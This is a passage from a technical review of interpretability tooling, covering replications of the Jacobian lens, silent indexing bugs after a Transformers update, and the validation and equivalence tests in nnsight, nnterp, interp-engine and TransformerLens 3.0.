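| Word associations | Low scores, but the group counted it as a success after reading examples |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The result on two-step questions is the most troubling. On Claude, the difference between swapping intermediates and swapping answers ruled out the simpler explanation. That difference was missing on Qwen, so the swaps don't show that the model first computes "France" and then uses it to get "Paris". Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy, and that the failures on poetry and arithmetic might come from experimenter error or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but until someone tests them, nobody using this lens on Qwen can rely on the paper's result for two-step reasoning. Nanda was still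 enthusiastic about the method overall, mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and strongly recommended running the paper's evaluations on every newly fitted lens, especially if a coding agent had written the implementation.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows why this is good advice. It fits lenses to 24 training checkpoints of one open model, and the method was wrong four times before it was right. The mistakes concerned which side of a layer to read, which layer to aim at, which positions to include and how to average. Every wrong version gave plausible numbers. For instance, reading a layer's input instead of its output produces the neighbouring layer's Jacobian, which matched a published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The mismatch could easily have been mistaken for noise. Two correct fits of the same checkpoint on different sets of 25 texts agreed at 0.987.

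An equivalence check against someone else's lens exposed the errors. The corrected code reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B at 0.998. Besides saving people computing time, hosted lenses give anyone who rewrites the method something to compare with.

The comparison only works if both sides use the same settings, and they don't. Gurnee and colleagues target the final layer in their main formula, but they explain in an appendix that the Sonnet 4.5 lens targeted the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. The Olmo lenses also target the second-to-last layer, and they skip the first four positions. The Qwen3-8B lens targets the final layer and skips the first sixteen positions.

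### A lens that lost on GPT-2

The most negative result comes from an independent programmer, a self-described beginner, who rewrote the lens to run GPT-2 on an ordinary Mac. The new code passed two implementation tests. With J set to the identity matrix, its output exactly matched the logit lens's. The computed gradients also matched the measured effects of small changes to the network, to within a relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

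The programmer then used 60 new prompts to check where each lens ranked the token to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The token's median rank under the Jacobian lens was in the thousands at early layers, while under the logit lens it stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and was nearly tied with the logit lens at the other.

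Passing the two tests is limited evidence that the implementation is correct. The first test sets J to the identity, so the fitted matrix doesn't affect the output and only the decoding step is tested. The gradient test confirms that the code differentiates some function correctly, but code that reads the wrong side of a layer would also pass. Both tests could miss all four of the Olmo mistakes. The GPT-2 code shows no particular sign of such a mistake, but comparing its matrices with ones that Anthropic's code had fitted to GPT-2 would have been a better check.

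The choice of positions affected the GPT-2 lens much more than the amount of text did. The first GPT-2 lens used 30 sequences, against 1,000 in the paper, but refitting on 150 barely changed the result. On Sonnet 4.5, even 10 sequences had been enough to beat the other lenses. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the GPT-2 lens's average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues had tried leaving out the first several tokens on Sonnet 4.5 and found no meaningful improvement, so a user who relied on that result would have ended up with a much worse lens for GPT-2.

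A more serious problem is that the comparison measured how well each lens predicts the next token. The programmer presented it as a direct test of the claim that the Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. But Gurnee and colleagues had already reported in their appendix that their lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does through most of the network. It was therefore expected that the Jacobian lens would do worse on this measure, although the size of the gap on GPT-2 is still surprising. Gurnee and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the GPT-2 result.

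The programmer's other measure was fairer to the Jacobian lens. It scored how much probability each lens gave to tokens up to five places ahead, which should suit a method that averages over future positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats, so it typically gave the right token several thousand times less probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap mostly widened with distance, from 5.0 nats to 7.3. These results are evidence against using the lens on GPT-2 to forecast upcoming text, but they are weaker evidence about hidden intermediate steps, because a concept the model is using, such as "spider", may never appear in the text.

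The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where it works unusually well, though it fails on model families such as BLOOM. The two GPT-2 models have 124 million and 355 million parameters, so they may do little multi-step reasoning for any lens to find. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the kind of workspace they describe. Testing whether the Jacobian lens reads intermediates in GPT-2 would require the swap experiment and questions that GPT-2 can answer in two steps, and the GPT-2 project included neither.

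### Common words and rank scores

The same project found a problem that can affect any lens scored by rank. Commas and words like "the" are often the correct next token, so a lens that always listed the most common tokens first, whatever its input, would still get respectable ranks.

GPT-2's final normalisation step favours common tokens. It adds the same bias vector whatever the input, and both lenses apply the step just before unembedding. The score that this vector gives each token had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. The programmer subtracted these scores and ran the comparison again. At the earliest layer, the logit lens's median rank worsened from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992 out of 50,257. Much of what had looked like early prediction was a preference for common tokens. The Jacobian lens was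 still worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so token frequency can't explain why it did worse.

Token frequency did explain the one time the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens. The lens did better at 7 of 11 layers when the programmer kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in each Jacobian and set the rest to zero. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and all of them were filler. Most of the remaining numbers belonged to two dimensions of the residual stream that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2 on almost any input.

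The paper's own reading tests also use rank scores, but they look for specific concepts such as "spider", so a list of common tokens would do badly on them. Token frequency could still favour some concepts over others. Nanda raised a related worry about the finding that Claude seems to represent foreign-language concepts in English, since English tokens may get more extreme scores simply because they are more common. Frequency is less of a problem for the swap experiments, which measure whether the model's answer changes to a particular word.

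Anyone who scores a lens by rank can check for the problem with almost no extra work by shuffling the answers, so that each readout is scored against the correct token for a different prompt. The score should fall sharply if the readout depends on the activation, but it would stay the same if the readout is just a list of common words.

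## Checks switched off for speed and errors that raise no warning: nnsight and nnterp

All the lens experiments above rely on hooks that read or change the activation the researcher intends. nnsight used to check part of this automatically. Its developers switched the check off by default in August 2024, and a year later a change in another library began to cause errors in people's interventions. The check could not have caught those errors even if it had been left on.

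### A trial run without numbers

In the version of nnsight that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in July 2024, users wrote an intervention inside a block of code called a *tracing context*. One line might take the output of layer 8 and the next might set it to zero. As Python reached these lines, nnsight gave the user a placeholder instead of the activation and stored each operation on it as a step in a graph. When the block ended, nnsight attached hooks to the modules the user had mentioned, ran the original model, and carried out each step when the computation reached the right module. Then it removed the hooks.

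This design delays error messages. Suppose a researcher asks for the eleventh token of a five-token prompt. Python accepts the line because the placeholder has no length yet, and the error appears only once the model is running. With a 70-billion-parameter model on a shared remote service, this delay could waste a lot of time.

Two options, *scan* and *validate*, made the error appear earlier. Scanning sent FakeTensors through the model. These are objects in PyTorch, the framework that runs most open models, and they have a shape, a number type and a device but no values. For a five-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the fake output of layer 8 has the shape 1 × 5 × 768. Validation then tried each of the user's operations on the fake outputs as the user added it. Trying to change an eleventh token in a five-token prompt would fail immediately, and so would adding a vector of 512 numbers to one of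 768.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present validation only as a sanity check that an intervention can execute. The trial run had no values, so it couldn't show whether an intervention changed the model's answer and therefore didn't test faithfulness. It was also incomplete as an execution check. Like any test of shapes, it couldn't detect a mix-up between layers. It also couldn't show whether a legal operation covered the intended tokens.

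### Off by default since version 0.3.0

nnsight's *Changelog* (2024) records the change in a single line. From version 0.3.0, released on 29 August 2024, tracing contexts set scan and validate to False by default. The line is in the list of breaking changes, which implies that both had been on before, and it gives no reason.

Speed is the most likely reason for switching the checks off. A fake run skips the arithmetic but still has to go through every module, and the time this adds matters more when the real run is short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts in GPT-2 XL at 0.073 seconds. Version 0.3.0 also introduced training loops that run on the remote server and may repeat the same trace thousands of times. The release added interventions that run only if some condition is true, too, and a FakeTensor has no values to test a condition on. The developers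 may have switched the checks off for that reason instead, or for both.

The same release added a separate scanning context for people who still wanted the trial run, so the check was off by default rather than removed.

The practical loss was fairly small. Users with validation off no longer get an automatic warning before the model runs, but PyTorch also raises an error for an impossible operation on real tensors, so they still find out about the eleventh token later.

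Another breaking change in version 0.3.0 could do more damage. Before then, `input` on a module returned all of the module's arguments, and users wrote `input[0][0]` to get the activations for the whole batch of prompts. From 0.3.0, `input` returned the first argument directly, so `input[0][0]` selected one token of one prompt. Old code that set `input[0][0][:]` to zero would still run but would change far less than before. Validation would have accepted it, because zeroing one token is a valid operation. The changelog did describe this change and give the new syntax.

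nnsight has since replaced the stored graph. In the design that came with version 0.5, the user's code runs in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it and then receives the real tensor. nnsight describes this in its guide for AI agents, which also explains that error messages point to the line the user wrote. This removes much of the old need for validation, since mistakes no longer surface in a graph that the user never sees.

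The trial run is still available as `model.scan()`. To validate an intervention, a user puts it inside a scan block, then runs it again in an ordinary trace. This is worth doing before a remote job, which may wait in a queue before any error can appear. Probably few users do it for a short local run. By November 2026, the nnsight package page mentioned `scan()` only in a list of further features, with the description "for shapes".

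In one case, the developers did give speed as the reason for running fewer of their own tests of the library. nnsight's *Releases* (2026) lists several new test files in version 0.5.14, from January 2026, including tests of debugging and remote execution. The same release set only two test files to run automatically on code changes, "for faster CI runs". Developers can still run the other tests by hand.

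That release also fixed a bug in how nnsight combined prompts into a batch. Prompts in a batch have to be equally long, so software pads the shorter ones and passes the model an *attention mask*, which marks the padding as positions to ignore. nnsight had been overwriting these masks incorrectly, so it could feed the original model the wrong input. A wrong mask can have the right shape, so a trial run on FakeTensors could miss the error. A simple equivalence check for this bug would be to run each prompt alone and compare the result with the batch.

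### When a layer returns a tensor instead of a tuple

nnsight takes most of its language models from Transformers, Hugging Face's library, and therefore inherits changes to it. In older versions of Transformers, a layer returned a *tuple*, an ordered list of objects. The first was the residual stream after that layer, and others, such as attention weights, could follow. Interpretability code was full of `output[0]`, meaning "the first object in the tuple".

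Version 4.54, from July 2025, simplified the model code. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) describe cutting the standard Llama files to 500 lines, partly by moving the code that collects attention weights and hidden states out of the model's main computation. According to Dumas, Llama and Qwen layers have returned the tensor itself instead of a tuple since 4.54, and this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". The tuple was probably dropped because the layers had only one thing left to return.

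The bugs raised no error because `output[0]` is valid whether the output is a tuple or a tensor. On a tuple it returns the first object, but on a tensor it indexes the batch dimension and returns only the first prompt.

Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of ten tokens each through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. The activation after a layer has the shape 8 × 10 × 4,096. To measure how much the model depends on it, the researcher ablates it with this line:

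`output[0][:] = 0`

With the older library, `output[0]` is the whole activation, and the line sets all 327,680 numbers to zero. With the newer one, `output[0]` has the shape 10 × 4,096 and contains only the first prompt's activation. The line sets 40,960 numbers to zero and leaves the activations for the other seven prompts unchanged. No error appears, and the model returns eight ordinary predictions.

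If eᵢ is the effect of the ablation on prompt i, the researcher wants the first of these averages and gets the second:

intended average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈) / 8

measured average = (e₁ + 0 + … + 0) / 8 = e₁ / 8

If the ablation would lower the logit difference by 4 on every prompt, the measured average drop is 0.5. The measured effect is about one eighth of the true effect when the prompts respond similarly, but it could be almost any value if the first prompt is unusual.

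A researcher might read a result of 0.5 as a modest but real effect and conclude that the model barely uses the layer. Someone comparing Llama with a model whose layers still returned tuples could report a large difference that came entirely from the library. The usual quick test with a single prompt wouldn't catch the error, because the new behaviour gives the right answer in that case. The error starts with the second prompt in the batch and gets worse as the batch grows.

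Small differences in how people write the same operation decide whether they get a warning:

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes all eight prompts | Zeroes only the first prompt, no error |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of every prompt | Zeroes the last of the 4,096 numbers at each token of the first prompt, no error |
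| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of every prompt | Stops with an error |
| `output[:] = 0` | Stops with an error | Zeroes all eight prompts |

The second and third lines do the same thing on a tuple, and many programmers would choose between them by habit. On a tensor, only the third line gives any sign of trouble.

nnsight's validation would have passed the two silent lines, whatever its default setting, because both are legal operations on tensors of those shapes. A user could have caught the mistake by printing the shape of `output[0]` during a scan and noticing that it had two dimensions instead of three, but would have had to know what to look for. Printing the effect on each prompt would also reveal it, since seven exact zeros are hard to explain any other way.

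The same change caused an obvious failure in an NVIDIA example that puts custom layers into Llama, which sbhavani (2026) repaired in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*. The layers still returned a tuple when the surrounding code expected a tensor, so the example failed and someone filed a bug report. sbhavani dates the problem to version 4.57 and Dumas to 4.54. They may have run into different stages of the same clean-up, since one problem concerns what layers return and the other what the model accepts from them.

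Nobody appears to have counted the affected experiments. Dumas says there are "many" but doesn't name any, and the researchers may not know their work is affected. If a paper gives the versions of both libraries, readers can at least work out whether it's at risk. The correct syntax has also kept changing. nnsight's guide from April 2026 used `output[0]` for both GPT-2 and Llama, while the package page in November showed GPT-2's layers being read without the `[0]`.

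### The tests nnterp runs when it loads a model

nnterp deals with the problem in two ways. Users write `model.layers_output[5]`, and nnterp returns the activation tensor whether the layer produced a tuple or not. It also tests each model at loading, before the user has run any experiment.

Dumas lists four tests. The first checks that modules return tensors of the expected shape, which for a layer is batch size by number of tokens by width of the residual stream. The second checks that the *attention probabilities*, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, sum to 1 for every token. They usually wouldn't if nnterp had hooked the wrong step of the calculation. The third changes activations and confirms that the output changes, which guards against a hook that doesn't write its new value. The fourth checks that skipping layers preserves causality.

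By Dumas's account, these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. Dumas doesn't say which test failed, but it was presumably the first, because a 10 × 4,096 tensor doesn't have the expected three dimensions. The third test could easily have passed, since zeroing one prompt out of eight still changes the output.

nnsight's validation checked whether an operation was possible on whatever shape the layer returned, while nnterp compares that shape with an expected one. nnterp can do this because it covers only transformer language models and can assume that their layers have a certain form. nnsight works with any PyTorch network, so it has no standard shape to test against.

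nnterp also pays the cost once per model load instead of on every trace, so users have less reason to turn the tests off. The package description for version 1.3.0 still has Dumas promising "fast validation checks" at loading.

Which tests run depends on the user's settings. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the attention tests run only if the user turns on access to attention probabilities, which requires a slower way of computing attention. This is reasonable because other users never read those probabilities. Setting `allow_dispatch=False`, which stops nnterp from loading the model's weights straight away, also skips some tests, presumably those that need real values, since a model without weights has shapes but no meaningful output to compare.

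nnterp also warns users whose versions of nnsight and Transformers differ from those its developers have tested, and suggests running the test suite by hand. One command does this, either for a named model or for a miniature model of the same architecture, which is cheaper. The warning is especially useful for errors like the one in 4.54, which arrive through an upgrade when nobody has touched the research code.

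The documentation lists problems that the tests don't rule out. A model may alter its attention probabilities after nnterp reads them, so a user could read correct probabilities that the model doesn't use in that form. Access to these probabilities also depends on variable names in Hugging Face's code, and Dumas expects that new releases may break it. Renaming modules may cause differences from the original model in some edge cases. Dumas also warns that nnterp may identify the wrong module in ways the tests miss.

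The original names still work. If someone loads Llama through nnterp and then writes `model.layers[5].output[0][:] = 0` out of habit, the loading tests pass, but the line has the same silent error as before. The tests cover only nnterp's own way of reaching activations.

The tests also don't cover the methods that come with the library. nnterp includes the logit lens, steering, and Patchscope, which inserts an activation into another prompt. Dumas describes all three as working across every supported model, but this means only that the code runs. The supported models include BLOOM, where the logit lens fails, so a user can load it, see every test pass and still get a meaningless table of tokens. Validating the methods on each model would be a much bigger job than testing shapes, and it's understandable that a thin wrapper doesn't attempt it.

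### A fast engine that ships its comparisons

In August 2026, Neuronpedia, which hosts lenses for open models, released interp-engine, the software behind the site's lenses, circuit tracing and steering (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). By default it runs on vLLM, a system for serving models quickly, and gives access to 34 standard points inside a model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes text more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers. A demonstration of the Jacobian lens on that model finished about seven times faster with the same outputs.

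This speed makes an equivalence check more necessary, because vLLM has its own implementations of models and nnsight's usual reassurance that the researcher is working with the original code doesn't apply. Lin reports comparing more than 50 models against Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines, and plans to repeat the comparisons periodically. The scripts are in the `validator` folder of the project's repository, so users can rerun them. TransformerLens, which also long relied on rewritten models, has a verification suite for a similar purpose.

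Lin writes that the comparisons exposed several incorrect outputs in engines other than interp-engine, and that the team helped fix them, though the announcement doesn't identify the engines or the errors. Finding these errors is better evidence that such tests are useful than finding none would have been.

Which errors the scripts can catch depends on what they compare. Two engines that give the same final predictions could still have different internal activations at some of the 34 points, for example because one reads a value before normalisation and the other after it. Lin mentions comparing outputs but doesn't say how many of the points this covers. Interventions need a separate comparison. When Llama's layers began returning tensors, the unmodified model still gave the right predictions, and the error appeared only when someone's code tried to change an activation. To catch it, a test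 would have to make the same change in both engines, on a batch of at least two prompts, and compare the results for every prompt.

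## Keeping the library's model equal to the original: TransformerLens

From 2022 until April 2026, TransformerLens normally rebuilt models instead of running the code Hugging Face distributes. It copied the weights of a model such as GPT-2 or Llama into its own transformer class, HookedTransformer. Any mistake in the copy meant that people were studying a different model from the one they wrote about. Version 3.0 wraps the original model instead, and its developers added a large suite of equivalence checks. They also changed a default that some standard analyses depend on, so code written for the old version can now identify the wrong token even when the model matches the original exactly.

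### One implementation for every model

HookedTransformer was convenient because every model had the same parts under the same names. A researcher who had written a patching experiment for GPT-2 could often run it on another model by changing one line. But someone had to express each new architecture in the common form, and any mistake changed the model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), a software engineer who had become primary maintainer two months earlier, calls the design beautiful in theory but describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs".

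TransformerLens' release notes list fixes for several such bugs. Version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for Llama 3.1. Llama models encode word order by rotating certain vectors through an angle that depends on a token's position, and the base sets how fast the angle grows. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotations again. According to its notes, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behavior in Transformers and fixed BLOOM models that gave "weird outputs" when they reused stored results from earlier tokens.

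A model whose rotations are slightly wrong may still write fluent text, especially after a short prompt, so users might not notice the error. Version 2.8.1 also included a tool for comparing logits between models, which let users check for such errors themselves.

### Folding and centring

TransformerLens also changed the weights on purpose, to make them easier to interpret. Most of the changes concern *layer normalisation*, the kind of normalisation GPT-2 uses. Writing an activation x₀ as a row of numbers, it works like this:

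x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)

x₃ = x₂ diag(w) + b_ln

The model learns the gain w, which stretches or shrinks each number separately, and the bias b_ln. diag(w) is a matrix with the gain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A linear layer with weights W and bias b comes next, so the two steps combine:

x₃W + b = x₂ diag(w)W + b_ln W + b = x₂W_eff + b_eff

W_eff = diag(w)W

b_eff = b + b_ln W

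*Folding* means storing W_eff and b_eff and dropping the separate gain and bias. The output is the same, and W_eff shows directly what the layer does with a normalised activation.

*Centring* uses the first line of the calculation. Every part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream first subtracts its mean, so adding the same constant to all 768 numbers doesn't change the output. TransformerLens therefore removes the mean in advance from all the weights that write to the residual stream. Centring would be a mistake with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation used in Llama, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module advises against folding biases or centring the folded weights when a model uses RMSNorm.

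The library also centres the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same amount from every token's logit. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. A last step moves some biases inside the attention layers. In a model with layer normalisation, these steps have the following effects, apart from rounding:

| Step | What stays the same | What changes |
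|---|---|---|
| Folding the normalisation | Logits and probabilities | Activations just after each normalisation |
| Centring the weights that write to the residual stream | Logits and probabilities | The residual stream, which loses its mean |
| Centring the unembedding | Probabilities and differences between logits | The logits themselves |
| Folding the value biases | The output of each attention layer | The separate outputs of its heads |

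Centring the unembedding isn't harmless for models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 2. These models apply one more function before softmax:

capped logit = c × tanh(logit / c)

With a cap c of 30, logits of 40 and 30 become 26.1 and 22.8, a difference of 3.3. If centring first subtracts 20 from each, the cap turns the resulting 20 and 10 into 17.5 and 9.6, a difference of nearly 8. The same token still ranks first, but its odds against the other rise from about 26 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1. TransformerLens's description of the centring step justifies it on the grounds that softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, and doesn't mention capped models. The loading code may skip the step for these models, but a Gemma user can make sure it is skipped by passing `center_unembed=False`.

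Two models with identical outputs can also react differently to the same intervention. An attention head averages vectors from the tokens it attends to, with weights that sum to 1. In GPT-2 each of these vectors includes the same *value bias*, so the head adds a constant to the residual stream whatever the text. Processing moves the constant from the head to the layer as a whole:

new output bias = old output bias + Σ (value bias × output weights), summed over heads

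Setting a head's output to zero removes the constant in the original GPT-2 but not in the processed version. The ablation results therefore differ, even though the two versions give the same probabilities before ablation, so a paper that zeroes heads should state which weights it used. Mean ablation avoids the problem because it keeps the constant in both versions.

### The default that changed in version 3.0

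In version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, a class called TransformerBridge loads the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it. An *adapter* for each architecture identifies the role of each original module, such as attention or normalisation. The bridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading, which applies the old folding and centring.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, because raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". It recommends against the mode for users whose logits must match Hugging Face's. Users therefore have to choose a setting based on the analysis they plan to run.

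*Direct logit attribution* divides a token's logit among the components that produced it. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and everything after it is linear once the scale of the normalisation is fixed. With folded and centred weights, the share of a component with output c is:

share = (c / s) · (column of W_eff for the token)

Here s is the number the final normalisation divides by. When the same line of code runs on raw weights, it uses W where the formula needs W_eff, so it leaves out the gain. It also doesn't subtract the mean of c, which centring would have removed.

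Leaving out the gain can change the answer. For example, suppose a three-dimensional residual stream has a final state of (1, −1, 0), which normalises to (1.22, −1.22, 0). The model's gain is (2, 0.5, 1) and its bias is zero. Token A's unembedding vector is (1, 0, 0) and token B's is (0, −1.5, 0).

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain left out | 1.22 | 1.83 | B |
| Gain included | 2.44 | 0.92 | A |

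The model predicts A, with a probability of 82% if A and B are the only tokens considered. The old code reports B. It ran on the right module with vectors of the right length, and the model's outputs matched Hugging Face's, so execution and equivalence checks would both have passed.

The bias can matter too. It produced much of the apparent early prediction in the independent GPT-2 test of the Jacobian lens. After folding, b_eff contains the bias's contribution, so code that multiplies by W_eff alone omits it. A logit lens can therefore look much better or worse at early layers depending on whether its code adds b_eff.

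Old scripts that still load models through HookedTransformer are safe for now, because that loader still processes the weights. The error appears when someone updates the loading line but not the analysis. TransformerLens includes the extra call in the main example of its migration guide, so a careful reader will avoid this. It's less clear whether someone who omits the call will get an error message. According to the migration guide, old hook names such as `hook_resid_pre` still work on a bridge, but according to the compatibility page, they work only after the call. If the guide is right, the old code runs to the end and prints B.

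The warning about the logit lens is also broader than it needs to be. The problem arises in code that normalises activations by hand. A lens that uses the model's own final normalisation module applies the gain automatically, and if the model has no cap, it gives the same probabilities with raw and folded weights.

Compatibility mode overwrites the weights in place, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. The same notebook cell can therefore give different results depending on whether an earlier cell enabled the mode. The bridge's `compatibility_mode` attribute shows whether the mode is on, and checking it before an attribution would take only one line of code.

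### A lens that needs folding turned off

The tuned lens has the opposite problem. Its tutorial for use with TransformerLens loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False`, and a comment in the code explains that the lens applies the final layer normalisation itself. If the unembedding matrix had already absorbed the normalisation's gain, the calculation would apply that gain twice. In the example above, the logits would become 4.88 and 0.46. The lens would still rank token A first but would overstate its probability as 99% instead of 82%.

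The tutorial turns off folding but leaves centring on. The lens's matrix A₈ was presumably trained on GPT-2's original residual stream, and here it is applied to one with the mean subtracted. The final normalisation would remove a constant added to its own input, but A₈ is applied first and can turn the missing constant into a difference in another direction. The effect may well be small. Loading the model without any processing would avoid it, and TransformerBridge now does that by default.

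### What verify_models tests

The bridge comes with a program called verify_models, which compares it with reference models in numbered phases and writes the scores to a public registry. TransformerLens' *Contributing* gives the pass marks as of June 2026, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes most of the comparisons:

| Phase | What it tests | Pass mark |
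|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw bridge against the Hugging Face model | 100% |
| 2 | Raw bridge against an unprocessed HookedTransformer, including hooks and gradients | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 3 | The same comparison with processed weights | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 4 | Quality of the text the model writes, scored by GPT-2 | 50%, but a low score can't fail a model |
| 7 | Image inputs | 75%, and the forward pass must succeed |
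| 8 | Audio inputs | 75%, and the forward pass must succeed |

The `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module lists phases 1 to 4 as the default. Phases 5 and 6 are optional and test the processing steps individually and in combination.

A model can reach the 75% pass mark despite a known fault. The TransformerLens repository's front page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, reproduces commit notes from the summer of 2026 that give an example. MPT models count as verified with 92.3% on phase 2, even though they have always failed one test of whether hooks fire. Users of these models should read the individual scores, as the developers recommend.

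Phase 4's leniency is easier to defend. The translation model M2M100 scored only 38.6% even though it produced exactly the same tokens as the Hugging Face version. The model needs a marker for the target language, and the test didn't supply one.

The suite has caught serious errors. The developers first tested the adapter for AFMoE, an architecture from the company Arcee, on a tiny model with random weights, which scored 100% on phases 1 to 3. A real AFMoE model with 6 billion parameters then passed phases 1, 2 and 4, but its loss in compatibility mode was 10.87 instead of 2.34. That is equivalent to choosing among more than 50,000 equally likely tokens instead of about 10. According to the commit note, folding changes what the model computes because AFMoE also normalises each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. The developers turned folding off for AFMoE and added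 a test for the error.

Testing the real model revealed what testing the miniature one had missed, but few models reach that stage. After a round of verification in July 2026, the registry listed 15,585 models, of which 1,109 (7%) counted as verified. Memory is one reason, because Phase 1 needs two copies of the model, which take up about 80 gigabytes for 10 billion parameters at ordinary precision. The developers didn't test models much larger than this in that round, so for several families of very large models they verified only a tiny version.

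The same round showed that a required test can be skipped even though no one has removed it. The developers used an option that skips the comparison with HookedTransformer. This also skipped the tests of logits and loss in compatibility mode, because the benchmark code made them depend on that comparison. A code review later pointed to problems in several adapters. When the developers called compatibility mode directly, it crashed on GLM models and gave slightly wrong probabilities for StarCoder2, whose miniature test model had scored 100% on phase 3. They fixed both problems and added regression tests.

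By the report's terms, this check was *switched off*, at least for that round, and the score didn't reflect that. The problem may grow, because HookedTransformer never supported most of the newer architectures and the developers intend to remove it in the next major version. In principle, phase 3 could compare the processed bridge with the raw one, without HookedTransformer, because folding and centring should leave an uncapped model's probabilities unchanged.

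Wrapping the original model hasn't removed the need for phase 1, either. For many models, the bridge rebuilds part of the attention calculation to give access to points inside it. When the developers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the rebuilt attention rotated vectors the way Llama does instead of the way ERNIE does, and the logits differed from the original's by up to 13.6. Another bug left the bridge's wrappers permanently in training mode, so outputs varied from run to run in any model configured with *dropout*, which randomly zeroes activations during training. The developers found it because a test model for ByteDance's Seed-OSS happened to have dropout turned on.

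### Telling a bug from rounding

Two correct implementations of a model rarely give exactly the same numbers, because computers round after every operation and the order of operations matters. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for the largest difference from Hugging Face:

| Precision and attention code | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, plain attention | Below 0.00005 |
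| 32-bit, faster fused attention | Below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16), plain attention | Below 0.01 |

A difference of 0.0001 or more in the first row is suspicious, but it could come from either a bug or rounding. To find out which, the developers recommend running both models again in 64-bit precision, which keeps about sixteen significant digits instead of about seven. A difference of 0.0002 caused by rounding then shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, to about 0.000000000002, while one caused by a wrong constant in the adapter stays near 0.0002. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* also needed 64-bit precision to check gradients, because GPT-2's large late-layer activations swamped the small changes at 32 bits.

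If the test points to a bug, the researcher next looks for the first place where the two models differ. Hugging Face models can return the residual stream after every layer, so the researcher can compare it with the bridge's. In the "Paris" example, that means comparing h₈ in the two models. TransformerLens counts layers from zero, so h₈ is `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` there and `hidden_states[8]` in Hugging Face's output. Comparing other activations, such as the query and key vectors inside attention, requires extra hooks on the original model.

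*Mixture-of-experts* models are a harder case. In each layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one receives the token, and the output changes abruptly. Folding is mathematically exact, but it can cause this switch because it changes where rounding happens. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in tests of Mixtral at half precision. It suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

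An error of 0.002 is negligible for most purposes, but rare large errors can occur even when the standard deviation is small. Someone studying which expert handles a particular token should check that the original model chooses the same expert.

### Tests that stopped running

While the developers built up the tests for the bridge, they skipped some tests for HookedTransformer. As of June 2026, *Test Quarantines*, the project's list of skipped tests, included three whole files of *acceptance tests*, which run complete models. The three files cover HookedTransformer and its two variants for other kinds of transformer. The stated reason is "CI test pollution", meaning that one test leaves something behind that makes another fail on the project's automatic test servers. The developers told contributors at the time that changes to HookedTransformer "land essentially untested at the acceptance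 level".

The loss is more serious than it might be for a retired feature because HookedTransformer still runs older research code and is the reference for phases 2 and 3. An error introduced in HookedTransformer could make a correct bridge look wrong. The list also includes a skipped test of whether patching gives the same results in both systems. Such a test would catch errors that affect only interventions.

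The available figures also show a drop in test coverage. Tests executed 77% of the lines in HookedTransformer's main file in January 2025, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, and 66% in May 2026, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). The quarantine may account for some of the drop, but the file also changed in those sixteen months.

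The developers have handled the lapse openly. Their list gives a reason for every skipped test and a condition for restoring it, and the project's rules forbid skipping a test just because it fails. The three files were disabled but not deleted, so anyone can still run them. It is unclear whether they run automatically again. TransformerLens' *Tests*, the testing guide as of September 2026, describes acceptance tests as part of the standard set for reviewing changes and refers contributors to the quarantine list, but doesn't mention these files.

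### What a match with the original settles

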